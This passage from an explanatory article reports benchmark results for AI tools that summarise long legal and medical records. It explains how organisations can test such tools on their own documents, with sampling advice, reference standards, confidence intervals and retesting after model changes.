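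|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 56.5% | 0.4% |
| Agent that searches the files | 68.2% | 1.1% |
| Same agent with checking tools and written procedures | 82.0% | 3.4% |

The checking tools are ordinary programs that compare dates, amounts and citations in the draft with the source documents and look for missing sections. The procedures list what the agent should inspect for each kind of task. Together, the tools and procedures raised the share of criteria met by 13.8 points, compared with 11.6 points from switching the agent to the larger GPT-5.5.

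The developers refined the system using failures on the same benchmark, so the gain could be smaller on other legal work, even though they took steps to keep answers out of the procedures. The system also did little to help an already strong model meet every criterion in a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from meeting 82.8 percent of criteria to 90.2 percent, but the number of tasks in which it met all of them rose only from 148 to 150. Missing facts and wrong numbers or dates were the largest named causes of the remaining errors.

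Other tests support working in steps. Reading case files in chunks greatly raised recall in the GAVEL test. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that, with every model tested, a multi-step workflow produced more complete hospital summaries than a single request, though it cost more.

### A remedy that failed

Parthenon tested whether giving GPT-5.4-mini a short summary of each document in advance would help it work with a long file. The summaries improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others, with a slight loss overall. Accuracy still fell as the documents grew longer.

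The worst losses came in tasks that required the agent to identify, extract or compare individual facts. The agent should have used the summaries to find the right document, but it treated them as the source, so it missed any fact they left out. A lawyer who read only the summaries would miss the same facts.

Having the model reason for longer did not reliably improve accuracy either. On ten hard tasks, it raised accuracy on average, but GPT-5.5 did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the one below it. On a few tasks, accuracy at the highest setting was less than half that at the medium setting.

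### How to run a test on your own documents

A hospital or law firm can't tell from these results how accurate a tool will be on its own files, and trying a few examples isn't enough to find out. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes a better method. The team had four chatbots summarise records of local government meetings in three places. They tried six prompts, ran each one five times, and compared the results with summaries people had written.

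All but one of the chatbots did better than people at writing summaries of about 200 words, but in summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included only about half of the facts in the human versions. A newsroom that tested only short summaries would have missed this. The chatbots date from 2025, so the test method is now more useful than the scores.

The test documents should be a random sample of recent work, plus a separate set of difficult ones: the longest files, bad scans, handwritten pages and records that contradict themselves. In Romanov's test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0 percent on one paper from 1987, while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3 percent on the same paper. Two of the papers in the test were available only as images, and the software that converted them to text had garbled some of the numbers. The organisation should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined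 average would not show how well the tool handles either set.

Before anyone sees the tool's output, the organisation should list the facts each summary needs and decide which errors are critical. Otherwise, reviewers may be tempted to decide afterwards that a missing fact wasn't important. For a discharge summary, critical errors might include a wrong dose, a missing allergy and an invented follow-up appointment.

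Two people should then set the reference standard separately, with a third to settle their disagreements. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used this method and still had to correct about a third of the labels it rechecked on whether a paper shared its data. The main cause was disagreement about what counted as sharing, so written definitions are worth the effort.

The models can help find errors in the reference. Romanov and colleagues noticed several, including a wrong conversion factor, because almost every model's answer differed from the published value. But checking only the answers that differ can raise the models' scores and never lower them, so the organisation should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match.

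Scorers should count omissions, unsupported claims and critical errors separately, without combining them into one percentage. They should run the tool on each document several times, because a single run can mislead. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2 percent in one of Romanov's runs and about 80 percent or less in the other four.

The same scorers should also mark the work that staff produce now, at their normal pace. They should not know who or what wrote each piece, and they need a list of facts to score against that is separate from the staff's own summaries. CJR used its long human summaries as the list of facts, so those summaries could not lose points for leaving something out.

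Finally, the test should include the reviewers. The organisation can plant a few known errors and omissions in a test copy of the output, which never reaches a patient or client, and count how many the reviewers catch in the time they will have in practice. It can then estimate the share of errors they catch instead of guessing.

### How many documents to test

If a tool gets 90 of 100 documents right, its true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower than 90 percent. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range:

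(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases the tool gets right, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the interval is about 83 to 94 percent, so the test can't distinguish a tool that fails one time in six from one that fails one time in 17.

Critical errors need a different calculation, because a good tool may make none during the test. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no critical errors in 300 independent cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A test of 300 cases with no critical errors therefore suggests that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For other test sizes with no critical errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit.

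| Independent cases | Range for true accuracy if 90% are right | Highest likely rate if there are no critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74–97% | 10% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 0.3% |

A small test can be enough to reject a tool, but not to approve one for dangerous work. If five of the first 30 documents contain a critical error, the true rate is probably at least 7 percent, and there may be no reason to continue testing. If none do, the rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

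Comparisons with staff are also uncertain. Suppose the tool gets 90 of 100 documents right and staff get 85, with nine that only the tool got right and four that only staff got right. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 27 percent of the time, so this five-point lead does not show that the tool is better.

### Why 300 claims are not 300 cases

Claims from one document tend to be right or wrong together. A bad scan can spoil a whole page of figures, and a model that mistakes the date of an operation may then get every later event wrong. Checking 30 claims in each of ten long documents would therefore give a less reliable estimate of the error rate than checking 300 claims spread across many documents, although it would be much less work.

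The formula that Hossain and colleagues apply to judges also works here. For documents with m claims each:

effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between errors in the same document is 0.2, then 300 claims, 30 from each of ten documents, give as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 44, independent claims. If 90 percent of the 300 are right, the range for the true accuracy is about 78 to 96 percent, compared with 86 to 93 percent if all 300 were independent. Taking three claims from each of 100 documents would give as much information as about 214 independent claims.

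Few organisations will know the correlation in advance. For critical errors, the simplest solution is to count the documents whose output contains at least one. To support a limit of 1 percent of documents with a critical error, the test needs 300 different documents, preferably about different patients or clients. Running 60 documents five times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because a document that causes an error once will often cause one again.

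### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the model, instructions and software that produced it. In Romanov's test, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2. Newer versions can also do worse. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on Google's FACTS test for documents.

The organisation should therefore ask the vendor to announce changes of model, and rerun part of the test regularly in case one goes unannounced. Retesting takes less work than the first test because the reference standard already exists. Duke keeps the cases its clinicians have checked and uses them to retest Scout whenever the model or the instructions change. The organisation should also keep some of the test documents from the people who write the instructions. If they adjust the wording until the tool passes on documents they have seen, the score will no longer measure how well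 it handles new ones.
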